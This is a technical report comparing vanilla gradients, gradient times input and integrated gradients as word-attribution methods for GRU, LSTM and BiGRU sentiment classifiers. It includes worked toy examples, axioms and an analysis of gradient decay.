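# Vanilla gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients for recurrent sentiment classifiers

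## What is being explained, and what would make an explanation faithful?

A sentiment classifier predicts whether the opinion in a text, such as a film review, is positive or negative. For some years, these classifiers were usually built as recurrent neural networks, which read the text one word at a time and update a running summary. The network outputs a probability but doesn't explain it. Attribution methods try to explain the prediction afterwards by scoring each word's contribution to it, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the text.

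Three of these methods start from the gradient, which neural-network software already computes during training. Vanilla gradient uses only its size, gradient times input multiplies it by the vector that represents the word, and integrated gradients averages it over a series of altered inputs before multiplying. The methods often give different scores for the same review and network, so anyone who wants to know what the network relied on has to decide which scores to believe. That requires some idea of what happens inside the network and what a correct explanation would be.

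### From words to a probability

*On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applies all three methods to three kinds of recurrent classifier. One of its example sentences, "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious," is short enough to follow in full.

The classifier first looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Du and colleagues used embeddings of 300 numbers from word2vec, a published set of word vectors. The sentence therefore enters the network as nine vectors, $x_1$ to $x_9$. The vector for "fun" is the same in every sentence, so any effect of word order or context has to come from the next stage.

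That stage is the recurrence. The network keeps a hidden state $h_t$ (150 numbers in these experiments), starts it at zero, and updates it at every word. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, the update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(b_r + W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})\\
u_t &= \sigma(b_u + W_u x_t + U_u h_{t-1})\\
g_t &= \tanh(b_g + W_g x_t + r_t \odot U_g h_{t-1})\\
h_t &= (1-u_t)\odot g_t + u_t \odot h_{t-1}
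\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ (for the word) and $U$ (for the old state) and the vectors $b$ are weights learned in training. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates $r_t$ and $u_t$ are vectors of values between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal is kept by multiplying it. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate $g_t$, which is the new material for this step. The update gate $u_t$ then mixes the old state with the candidate. Where $u_t$ is 0.9, the new state is nine tenths old state and one tenth candidate.

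By the time the GRU processes "tedious", any trace that "fun" left in the state has passed through four more update gates. If a gate entry is 0.9 at every step, about 66% of that trace survives directly, compared with about 6% if the entry is 0.5.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries a second vector alongside the hidden state, the cell state $c_t$, and has three gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
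f_t &= \sigma(b_f + W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1})\\
i_t &= \sigma(b_i + W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1})\\
o_t &= \sigma(b_o + W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1})\\
g_t &= \tanh(b_g + W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1})\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

In an LSTM, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. Because the forget and input gates are separate, both can be near 1, so the cell state can grow well past 1 in magnitude before the final tanh squashes it. A GRU uses a single gate for both roles, so adding new content means discarding some of the old.

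A bidirectional GRU, or BiGRU, consists of two separate GRUs. One reads the sentence from the first word to the last, the other from the last to the first, and the classifier joins their final states end to end:

$$h = \overrightarrow{h}_T \oplus \overleftarrow{h}_1$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\oplus$ means concatenation. The backward GRU finishes on word 1, so its final state has index 1. Both final states depend on the whole text, but the forward GRU processes "tedious" last and the backward GRU processes it first. A BiLSTM joins two LSTMs in the same way.

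What remains is a single multiplication. The output layer turns the final state into one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_c = W_c h_T, \qquad y_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

$W_c$ is the row of output weights for class $c$, and a BiGRU uses the joined state $h$ in place of $h_T$. With two classes, the output depends only on the difference between the logits, since $y_{pos} = \sigma(z_{pos} - z_{neg})$.

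Du and colleagues' GRU gave the sentence about the fight scenes a 51.6% probability of being positive, their LSTM gave it a 96.2% probability of being positive, and their BiGRU gave it a 62.7% probability of being negative. Those probabilities correspond to logit gaps of about 0.06, 3.2 and −0.5. Yet the three architectures were about equally accurate, scoring between 80.4% and 81.9% on a standard set of film-review sentences. So there is no one right heatmap for this sentence, because an explanation has to describe what one particular network did with it.

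### A score per word, and the gradient behind it

An attribution score is a number for how much a word contributed to the prediction of a chosen class. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) define it as the word's importance for or against that class, so the score depends on which class is chosen. Du and colleagues drew all their heatmaps of the fight-scenes sentence for the positive class, including the one for the BiGRU, which had predicted negative. To explain a single prediction, Arras, Osman and colleagues recommend the class that the network predicted. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) had used the true class in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. The predicted and true classes differ only when the network is wrong. In that case, a heatmap for the predicted class shows which words led to the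 error, while a heatmap for the true class shows which words counted for and against the correct answer.

To see where a gradient comes in, suppose one of the 300 numbers in the embedding of "fun" goes up by a tiny amount while everything else stays put. The logit $z_c$ moves a little, and the ratio of the two changes is a partial derivative. The gradient at "fun" is the list of all 300 partial derivatives. For a small change $\delta$ to the embedding it predicts the effect on the logit:

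$$z_c(x_t + \delta) \approx z_c(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} z_c \cdot \delta$$

This holds only close to the input. A small step away from "fun" generally doesn't reach another word, and removing the word is not a small step.

Nine words with 300 numbers each make 2,700 partial derivatives. Backpropagation gets all of them in one sweep. The network first runs forward and stores its states. The backward pass then starts at the logit, where the derivative with respect to the final state is just $W_c$, and applies the chain rule one word at a time towards the start of the text. For a GRU this gives

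$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_t} = W_c\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The gradient for "tedious", the last word, needs none of the factors in the middle. The gradient for "fun" needs four, but the sweep has already multiplied them together by the time it reaches that word, so each further word takes only one more step. In an LSTM, the sweep also carries the cell state. In a BiGRU, it runs in both directions, and each word's gradient is the sum of the two results.

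For explanations, the backward pass starts from the prediction, as *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) points out, whereas in training it starts from the loss, which measures the error against the correct label. The prediction can be either the logit or the probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit gap times $y(1-y)$. This factor is 0.25 for the undecided GRU above and 0.04 for the confident LSTM. It is the same for every word in a review, so it doesn't reorder them, but it makes scores from different reviews hard to compare. The logit of one class alone leaves out the other class and can rank the words differently.

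Whichever output is chosen, the result is 300 numbers per word, but the heatmap shows only one. How a method reduces the 300 numbers to one matters a great deal.

### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should stop confusing two qualities people want in an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

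If a classifier's training reviews mention an actor mostly in connection with well-liked films, the classifier may well learn to treat the actor's name as evidence for the positive class. When it then predicts positive for a lukewarm review because the name appears in it, a faithful heatmap should highlight the name, even though no reader would call it a sentiment word. A heatmap that highlighted a mildly approving adjective instead would look more sensible, but it would be wrong and would hide the defect that someone checking the classifier needs to find.

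Similar cases have turned up in practice. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied integrated gradients to a network that classifies questions by answer type, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a trigger for yes/no questions. Du and colleagues describe an LSTM that classified a sentence calling someone "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence. REAT, their own attribution method, gave "terribly" the largest contribution to that prediction. They then found that both "terrible" and "terribly" consistently counted against the positive class. This is consistent with the network treating the two words alike, though the evidence comes from the same attribution method.

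Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether a heatmap matched the workings of the network would already understand the network and wouldn't need the heatmap. They also rule out human-made labels, because a method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and labels bring in people's views of what the model should have done. By this standard, Du and colleagues' "interpretability" measure, which checks the scores against human lists of positive and negative words, measures plausibility.

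Without human judgment as the standard, a strange-looking heatmap is hard to diagnose, because either the network or the method may be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an experiment that would separate these two causes from a third, that altering the input had itself produced the odd result, so they argued from axioms instead. Others have run tests, such as deleting high-scoring words or building inputs where the right answer is known in advance. All such tests are proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about evaluating faithfulness, notes that they rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model, and it treats evaluation as an open problem.

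Any list of word scores is also limited in how faithful it can be. Du and colleagues give the example "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", in which "dislike" is negative by itself but "not dislike" isn't. We cannot record this well with one number per word. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of heatmaps to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which they do not endorse. They advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews and still fail on question answering, which is a good reason to look at one task and one family of models at a time.

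### The datasets and the first papers

Three collections of English reviews appear repeatedly. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews in five classes from very negative to very positive. A two-class version drops the neutral sentences and leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. Yelp Review Polarity, from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews in two classes. Du and colleagues kept only the reviews of up to 40 words. IMDB, which Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page distributes, has 25,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing.

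Gradient heatmaps came to text from computer vision. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, tried them on a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a BiLSTM that they had trained on SST. They plotted the absolute derivative for each of the 60 embedding dimensions separately and never reduced the gradient to one number per word. They define this derivative as that of the class score, but describe the plotted values as derivatives of the loss. Arras, Montavon and colleagues squared the derivatives and added them up for each word.

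Li and colleagues wrote the first paper to use gradients on recurrent sentiment classifiers, and it includes a case where the gradients were unfaithful. For "I hate the movie", all three of their networks had their highest gradient values at "hate", and the BiLSTM had values near zero everywhere else. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the plain recurrent network's high values all fell in the second clause. But the network classified the whole sentence as very negative, and when given the second clause alone, it confidently classified that as positive. It must therefore have used "I hate the movie", which the gradients did not show. Li and colleagues drew the same conclusion and suggested that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for a highly nonlinear model.

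Gradient times input is slightly older. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) used it in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* to look for the sentences that best summarise an IMDB review. Their network was convolutional, so it slid small filters over the text and had no recurrence. They started the backward pass from the loss for the opposite of the predicted label, took the dot product of gradient and embedding, and ranked sentences by its absolute value, which discards the sign that later users of the method rely on. A separate word-counting classifier reached 82.8% accuracy on the top-ranked fifth of each review's sentences, against 83.0% on whole reviews and 73.2% on a random fifth. This is good evidence that the chosen sentences carried the sentiment, but Denil and colleagues didn't test whether the convolutional network had relied on them.

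Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017, along with a set of axioms. They demonstrated the method on image and chemistry models and on two text models, a convolutional question classifier and an LSTM-based translation system. None of these classified sentiment. For text, they recommended using all-zero embeddings as the baseline, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors.

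## How does each method turn gradients into a score for a word?

A heatmap of the sentence about the fight scenes shows one score per word, so each method must reduce each word's 300-number gradient to a single number. The methods differ in where they compute the gradient and whether they multiply it by the word's embedding.

Below, $f$ is the output to explain, either the logit or the probability of the chosen class. The text is a sequence of embeddings $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ with $D$ numbers each, and $g_t = \nabla_{x_t} f(x)$ is the gradient at word $t$. A toy classifier keeps the arithmetic short. It reads two words, each with an embedding of just one number, and outputs

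$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tanh(x_1 + x_2)$$

where values above zero mean positive sentiment. The embedding of "great" is 2 and that of "dull" is −0.5, so a review made of these two words gets tanh(1.5) = 0.905. The toy has no gates and ignores word order, but the tanh is enough to make the three methods disagree.

### Vanilla gradient

The usual formula is the L2 norm, or length, of the gradient vector:

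$$S_t = \lVert g_t \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,d}}\right)^2}$$

1. Run the classifier forward on the text and choose the class to explain.
2. Run one backward pass from that class's output to the embeddings.
3. Take the L2 norm of each word's gradient.

Scoring every word this way takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. If a word's embedding moves a tiny distance in any direction, the output changes by at most that distance times the word's score, which is the norm of its gradient.

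Other reductions are in use, and they can put the words in a different order. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, and the gradient was (0.5, 0) at "fun" and (0.3, −0.3) at "tedious":

| Reduction | Formula | "fun" | "tedious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_d g_{t,d}^2}$ | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Squared L2 norm | $\sum_d g_{t,d}^2$ | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| L1 norm | $\sum_d \lvert g_{t,d} \rvert$ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
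| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{D}\sum_d \lvert g_{t,d} \rvert$ | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Signed sum | $\sum_d g_{t,d}$ | 0.50 | 0 |

"Fun" scores highest under the L2 norm, and "tedious" scores highest under the L1 norm. Squaring the L2 norm keeps the order, but a word with twice the norm gets four times the score. Dividing the L1 norm by $D$ only rescales it. In the signed sum, the two derivatives at "tedious" cancel, so the word scores zero even though the output is sensitive to it.

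Du and colleagues use the L2 norm, as does *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018), whose comparison includes GRU and LSTM classifiers. Arras, Montavon and colleagues use the squared L2 norm, as do Arras, Osman and colleagues. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses the L1 norm, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) tries both the mean absolute value and the L2 norm. Li and colleagues did not combine the dimensions in their sentiment heatmaps, but for a second network, trained to reproduce its input sentence, they averaged over the 1,000 dimensions of each word vector. *QUACKIE* (2020), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses the signed sum.

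"Mean" is ambiguous because it can refer to the mean of the derivatives or of their absolute values. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) test the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the mean as separate versions in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. A mean of absolute values would rank words the same way as the L1 norm, so they presumably average the signed derivatives.

One mathematical reason to prefer the L2 norm is that it doesn't depend on the individual axes of a word2vec space, which have no fixed meaning. Rotating all the embeddings, with a matching rotation of the weights applied to them, would leave every prediction and L2 norm unchanged but would change the L1 norms and signed sums. In practice the difference can be small. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) found that the L2 norm scored slightly higher than averaging on an LSTM trained on IMDB,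 with a mean of 0.583 against 0.568 across the study's measures.

A bigger problem is that a norm is never negative, so it cannot separate words that count for a class from words that count against it. When Arras, Montavon and colleagues ranked all the words in the SST test sentences by their squared gradient norm for the class "very positive", the top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". If there are only two classes and $f$ is a probability, the heatmap is the same for both. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for "positive" and "negative" differ only in sign and have the same norm.

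Keeping the signs of the derivatives doesn't solve this. A positive signed sum means that the output would rise if all 300 numbers in the embedding went up by the same small amount, which is weak evidence of whether the word itself raises or lowers the output. In the toy classifier, the derivative is 1 − tanh²(1.5) = 0.18 for both words. It is positive even for "dull", because a higher embedding for "dull" would make the review more positive. We also need to know that the embedding is negative to conclude that "dull" lowers the output.

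### Gradient times input

Gradient times input brings in the embedding through a dot product:

$$S_t = g_t \cdot x_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, x_{t,d}$$

1. Run the classifier forward on the text and choose the class to explain.
2. Run one backward pass from that class's output to the embeddings.
3. Multiply each number in a word's gradient by the matching number in its embedding, and add up the products with their signs.

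The cost is again one forward and one backward pass, since the extra multiplications are negligible.

The formula follows from asking how much the output would drop if the word's embedding were zero. The gradient's linear approximation for a small change $\delta$, known as a first-order Taylor expansion, gives an estimate if we set $\delta = -x_t$:

$$f(x_{t \to 0}) \approx f(x) + g_t \cdot (-x_t) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) - f(x_{t \to 0}) \approx g_t \cdot x_t$$

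Here $x_{t \to 0}$ is the text with a zero vector in place of word $t$. A positive score means that the output would fall without the word, so the word counts for the class, while a negative score means that the word counts against it.

Denil and colleagues reached the same dot product another way. One can represent a word as a vector with a 1 in that word's position and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by a matrix gives the word's embedding. The derivative of the output with respect to the 1 is $g_t \cdot x_t$. Reducing the 1 to 0 shrinks the embedding to the zero vector, so both derivations describe the same change.

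In the toy classifier, "great" scores 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 and "dull" scores 0.18 × (−0.5) = −0.09. The signs are right, but the sizes are poor estimates. Setting "great" to zero takes the output from 0.905 to tanh(−0.5) = −0.46, a drop of 1.37, so the estimate is only about a quarter of the true effect. The gradient at the input is small because the tanh has nearly levelled off when its argument is 1.5. The estimate uses that same gradient for the whole change, although the curve is much steeper near zero.

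Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the score measures. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments that produce a final capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second got $105,000 of the final capital from the first and $10,000 from the second. Ancona and colleagues call the gradients a local attribution and the products a global one, and argue that an explanation usually needs the global kind. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for text, between "sensitivity" and "saliency". The investment example is a good argument that the size of a gradient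 doesn't measure a contribution, but it doesn't show that gradient times input measures the contribution well in a nonlinear model.

Some versions of gradient times input discard the sign. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, defines the score as the absolute value of the dot product. In *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, Wu and Ong (2021) multiply entry by entry and take the L2 norm of the products, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* includes the same version. Taking the norm can also change which words stand out, because a word whose products are 0.5 and −0.5 has a sum of 0 but a norm of 0.71.

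The names can also be misleading. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) lists a "vanilla gradient" method that scores each word by the product of gradient and input, which this report calls gradient times input.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the input with an average of the gradients at many inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) illustrated a reason for this in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, which presents an early version of the method. They scaled each of thirty photographs from black to full brightness and tracked an image classifier's output. For most of the photographs, the output had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness, so the gradient at full brightness was small even though the output had changed earlier.

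For text, the method moves from a baseline $x'$, often all-zero embeddings, to the actual input in a straight line:

$$S_t = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the classifier reads the baseline, and at $\alpha = 1$ it reads the real text. With a zero baseline and $\alpha = 0.5$, every word has half its embedding. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

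$$S_t \approx (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_t} f\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

1. Choose the class to explain, a baseline and a number of steps $m$.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, build the input that lies $k/m$ of the way from the baseline to the text, run the classifier forward and backward on it, and store the gradient at every word.
3. Average the $m$ gradients for each word.
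4. Take the dot product of that average with $x_t - x'_t$.
5. Run the classifier forward on the baseline, and check that the word scores add up to roughly $f(x) - f(x')$. If they don't, increase $m$.

In the toy classifier with a zero baseline, the two embeddings at point $\alpha$ are $2\alpha$ and $-0.5\alpha$, which add up to $1.5\alpha$. The average gradient is

$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - \tanh^2(1.5\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha = \frac{\tanh(1.5)}{1.5} = 0.603$$

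or more than three times the gradient at the input. Multiplying by the embeddings gives 1.21 for "great" and −0.30 for "dull". These add up to 0.905, which is exactly the output, since $f$ is 0 at the baseline. The approximation with five steps would add up to only 0.78, and with twenty steps to 0.87, so the check in step 5 catches a sum that is too coarse.

The exact scores always add up in this way. To prove it, let $\varphi(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

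$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{x_t} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) \cdot (x_t - x'_t)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and $\sum_t S_t$, the sum of the integrated gradients, on the right. The equality of these two sides is called completeness. The proof needs $f$ to be differentiable along the path, which holds for GRUs and LSTMs because sigmoid and tanh are smooth.

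Integrated gradients takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes, plus one forward pass for the check. Sundararajan and colleagues found an $m$ of 20 to 300 enough in most of their applications, but used 100 to 1,000 for their LSTM translation system. This makes the method much slower than gradient times input. An alternative is occlusion, which measures the effect of zeroing each word directly and takes one forward pass per word. Arras, Osman and colleagues measure computation in recurrent steps, so that a single pass over $T$ words takes $T$ steps. By that measure, gradient times input takes $2T$ steps, occlusion about $T^2$ and integrated gradients $2mT$. With $m = 50$, the value Poerner and colleagues used, integrated gradients takes 2,000 recurrent steps for a 20-word sentence, while occlusion takes 400. For a 200-word review, integrated gradients takes 20,000 and occlusion 40,000.

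Occlusion and integrated gradients don't measure the same thing, though, as the toy classifier shows:

| Score | "great" | "dull" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.36 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.21 | −0.30 | 0.905 |
| Occlusion | 1.37 | −0.06 | 1.31 |

Integrated gradients comes much closer to occlusion than gradient times input does for "great", but is further away for "dull". Ancona and colleagues show that the occlusion score is also an input multiplied by an average gradient, but the average is over inputs in which only that feature grows from zero to its full value. In integrated gradients, all the words grow together. "Dull" makes little difference once "great" is fully present, because the tanh has levelled off, but more while both are still small. Ancona and colleagues see occlusion as better at describing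 features in isolation and integrated gradients as better at capturing features that act together, so deleting one word at a time is not a neutral test of integrated gradients.

### When gradient times input and integrated gradients agree

If the classifier were linear, the multiplied methods would all give the same scores. Take $f(x) = \sum_t w_t \cdot x_t + b$, where $w_t$ is a fixed vector of weights for position $t$. The gradient at word $t$ is $w_t$ at every input, so its average along any path is also $w_t$. With a zero baseline,

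$$S_t^{\text{integrated}} = (x_t - 0) \cdot w_t = x_t \cdot w_t = S_t^{\text{gradient times input}}$$

Occlusion also gives $w_t \cdot x_t$, since zeroing a word removes exactly that term. With a nonzero baseline, integrated gradients and gradient times input give different scores, because integrated gradients multiplies by $x_t - x'_t$ while gradient times input still multiplies by $x_t$. Vanilla gradient gives $\lVert w_t \rVert$, which differs from the other scores even for this linear model.

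A trained network can be nearly linear. Ancona and colleagues found that the methods that multiply by the input were equivalent in practice on a very shallow feed-forward network for IMDB, and concluded that each word contributed to the output almost independently of context. Agreement between gradient times input and integrated gradients on a recurrent classifier would be weaker evidence of near-linearity, since the two can match on one text if the gradient at the input equals the average gradient along the path. But a large disagreement shows that the gradient changes along the path.

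### Which axioms the scores satisfy

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed several axioms for these scores. *Sensitivity (a)* requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. *Sensitivity (b)* requires a score of zero for a feature that the function does not depend on. *Implementation invariance* requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output on every input, even if their weights differ. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

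| Axiom | Vanilla gradient (L2) | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | No | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity (b) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | Only in special cases, such as a linear model with a zero baseline | Yes |

All three methods are implementation invariant because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, to show that gradients can violate sensitivity (a). The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so vanilla gradients and gradient times input both give the only feature a score of 0. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 1.

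GRUs and LSTMs use tanh and sigmoid, which never become exactly flat, so the problem in these networks is usually a score that is far too small. For $f(x) = \tanh(x)$ at $x = 5$, the output is 0.9999 but gradient times input is 0.0009.

Completeness puts scores in units of the model's output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that this property grounds the size and sign of a score. A score of −0.30 for "dull" means that the word accounts for a change of −0.30 in the output, whereas a gradient norm of 0.18 is not an amount of output. The gradient norm also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights applied to them would leave all predictions unchanged but halve every gradient. Scores from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with a zero baseline would not change. *A Rigorous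 Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a more general form of this property, affine scale invariance, which also covers shifts of the input and baseline.

But completeness fixes only the total, which can be split between the words in many ways. In the toy classifier, adding "great" first raises the output from 0 to 0.96, and then adding "dull" lowers it by 0.06. Adding "dull" first gives −0.46 for "dull" and 1.37 for "great". Both splits add up to 0.905, as do the integrated gradients scores of 1.21 and −0.30. Each of the three splits comes from a different path between the baseline and the input.

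Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path with a symmetry argument. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the features have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they should get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function, though averages over several paths can guarantee it too. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of sharing costs, averages over every order in which the features could be added, and would give 1.17 to "great" and −0.26 to "dull". Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective", but point out that Shapley–Shubik takes far more computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) expresses a similar reservation about the later uniqueness proofs, each of which fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms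 are a good reason to prefer integrated gradients to gradient times input as an account of the total, but they can't establish that its split between the words matches how a particular GRU used them.

### Integrated gradients without the multiplication

Some papers average the gradient along the path but never multiply by $x_t - x'_t$. The score is then the norm of the average gradient:

$$S_t = \left\lVert \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha \right\rVert_2$$

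The unmultiplied variant is a different method, although it often goes by the same name. In the toy classifier it gives 0.60 to both "great" and "dull", so the sign no longer distinguishes the two words and the scores no longer add up to the output. It still satisfies sensitivity (a), because if only one word differs from the baseline and the output changes, the average gradient at that word can't be zero. It therefore handles saturation but otherwise has the same limits as vanilla gradients.

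Poerner and colleagues define the integrated gradient without multiplying by the input, then reduce it to a score for each word in two ways: by taking its L2 norm or its dot product with the word's embedding. Their baseline is zero, so the dot-product version is integrated gradients as Sundararajan and colleagues defined it. The L2 version leaves out the multiplication. They reduce the plain gradient in the same two ways and apply all four combinations to both the logit and the probability, which makes eight methods.

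Du and colleagues describe their version less clearly, as integrating all vanilla gradients between an all-zero baseline and the input. They don't mention a multiplication or a reduction. They might have used the original method, the norm of the average gradient, or the average of the norms. The last is possible because their definition of vanilla gradient already includes the L2 norm. Only the original method could have given "tedious" a negative score.

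## Why do the three methods disagree on a GRU or an LSTM?

Gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same scores on a linear classifier with a zero baseline, but GRUs and LSTMs are not linear. The signal from an early word passes through many steps before it reaches the output, the sigmoid and tanh units flatten out when their inputs are large, and the gates multiply signals that both depend on the words. Each of these can make the scores differ, and the best method is not the same for all three.

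### Distance from the end of the text

The gradient at an early word contains a long product of Jacobians. A Jacobian here is the matrix of partial derivatives of one hidden state with respect to the previous one. For a GRU, differentiating the update rule gives

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = \mathrm{diag}(u_t) + \mathrm{diag}(1-u_t)\,\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \mathrm{diag}(h_{t-1}-g_t)\,\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

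where $\mathrm{diag}(v)$ is a matrix with the entries of $v$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term $\mathrm{diag}(u_t)$ is the direct path, on which the update gate simply copies part of the old state. The other two terms describe how the old state alters the candidate and the gate. If we keep only the direct path at every step, the gradient at word $t$ becomes

$$W_c \left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \mathrm{diag}(u_k)\right) \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

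Du and colleagues use the same product of gates in REAT to discount what each word added to the state. If the update gate is 0.9 at every step, a word 20 steps from the end keeps $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ of its contribution, compared with about a millionth if the gate is 0.5.

The remaining terms can add to this or cancel it. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows that if every Jacobian has a norm of at most some $\eta < 1$, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^{T-t}$. If the Jacobians stretch some direction, the gradient can grow with distance.

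In an LSTM, the direct path runs through the cell state:

$$W_c\,\mathrm{diag}\big(o_T \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_T)\big) \left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \mathrm{diag}(f_k)\right) \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Along an LSTM's cell-state path, the gradient is multiplied by the forget gate at every step, but by the output gate and the slope of the tanh only once, at the end. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified formula that repeats the last two factors at every step, which exaggerates the decay. If the forget gate is 0.9 and the product of the other two factors is 0.5, the gradient along this path after 20 steps is about 0.06, but the simplified formula gives about $10^{-7}$. *h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) separates the cell-state path from the paths through the hidden state, and shows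 that large weights can make the gradient through the hidden-state paths much larger than the gradient through the cell state. So even the correct product of forget gates is only a rough guide to the full gradient.

A BiGRU has a second route for each word. In a 40-word text with all update gates at 0.9, the direct paths keep these shares of the signal:

| Word | Forward GRU | Backward GRU |
|---|---|---|
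| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.02 |

The backward GRU rescues the first word, but neither GRU rescues the middle ones.

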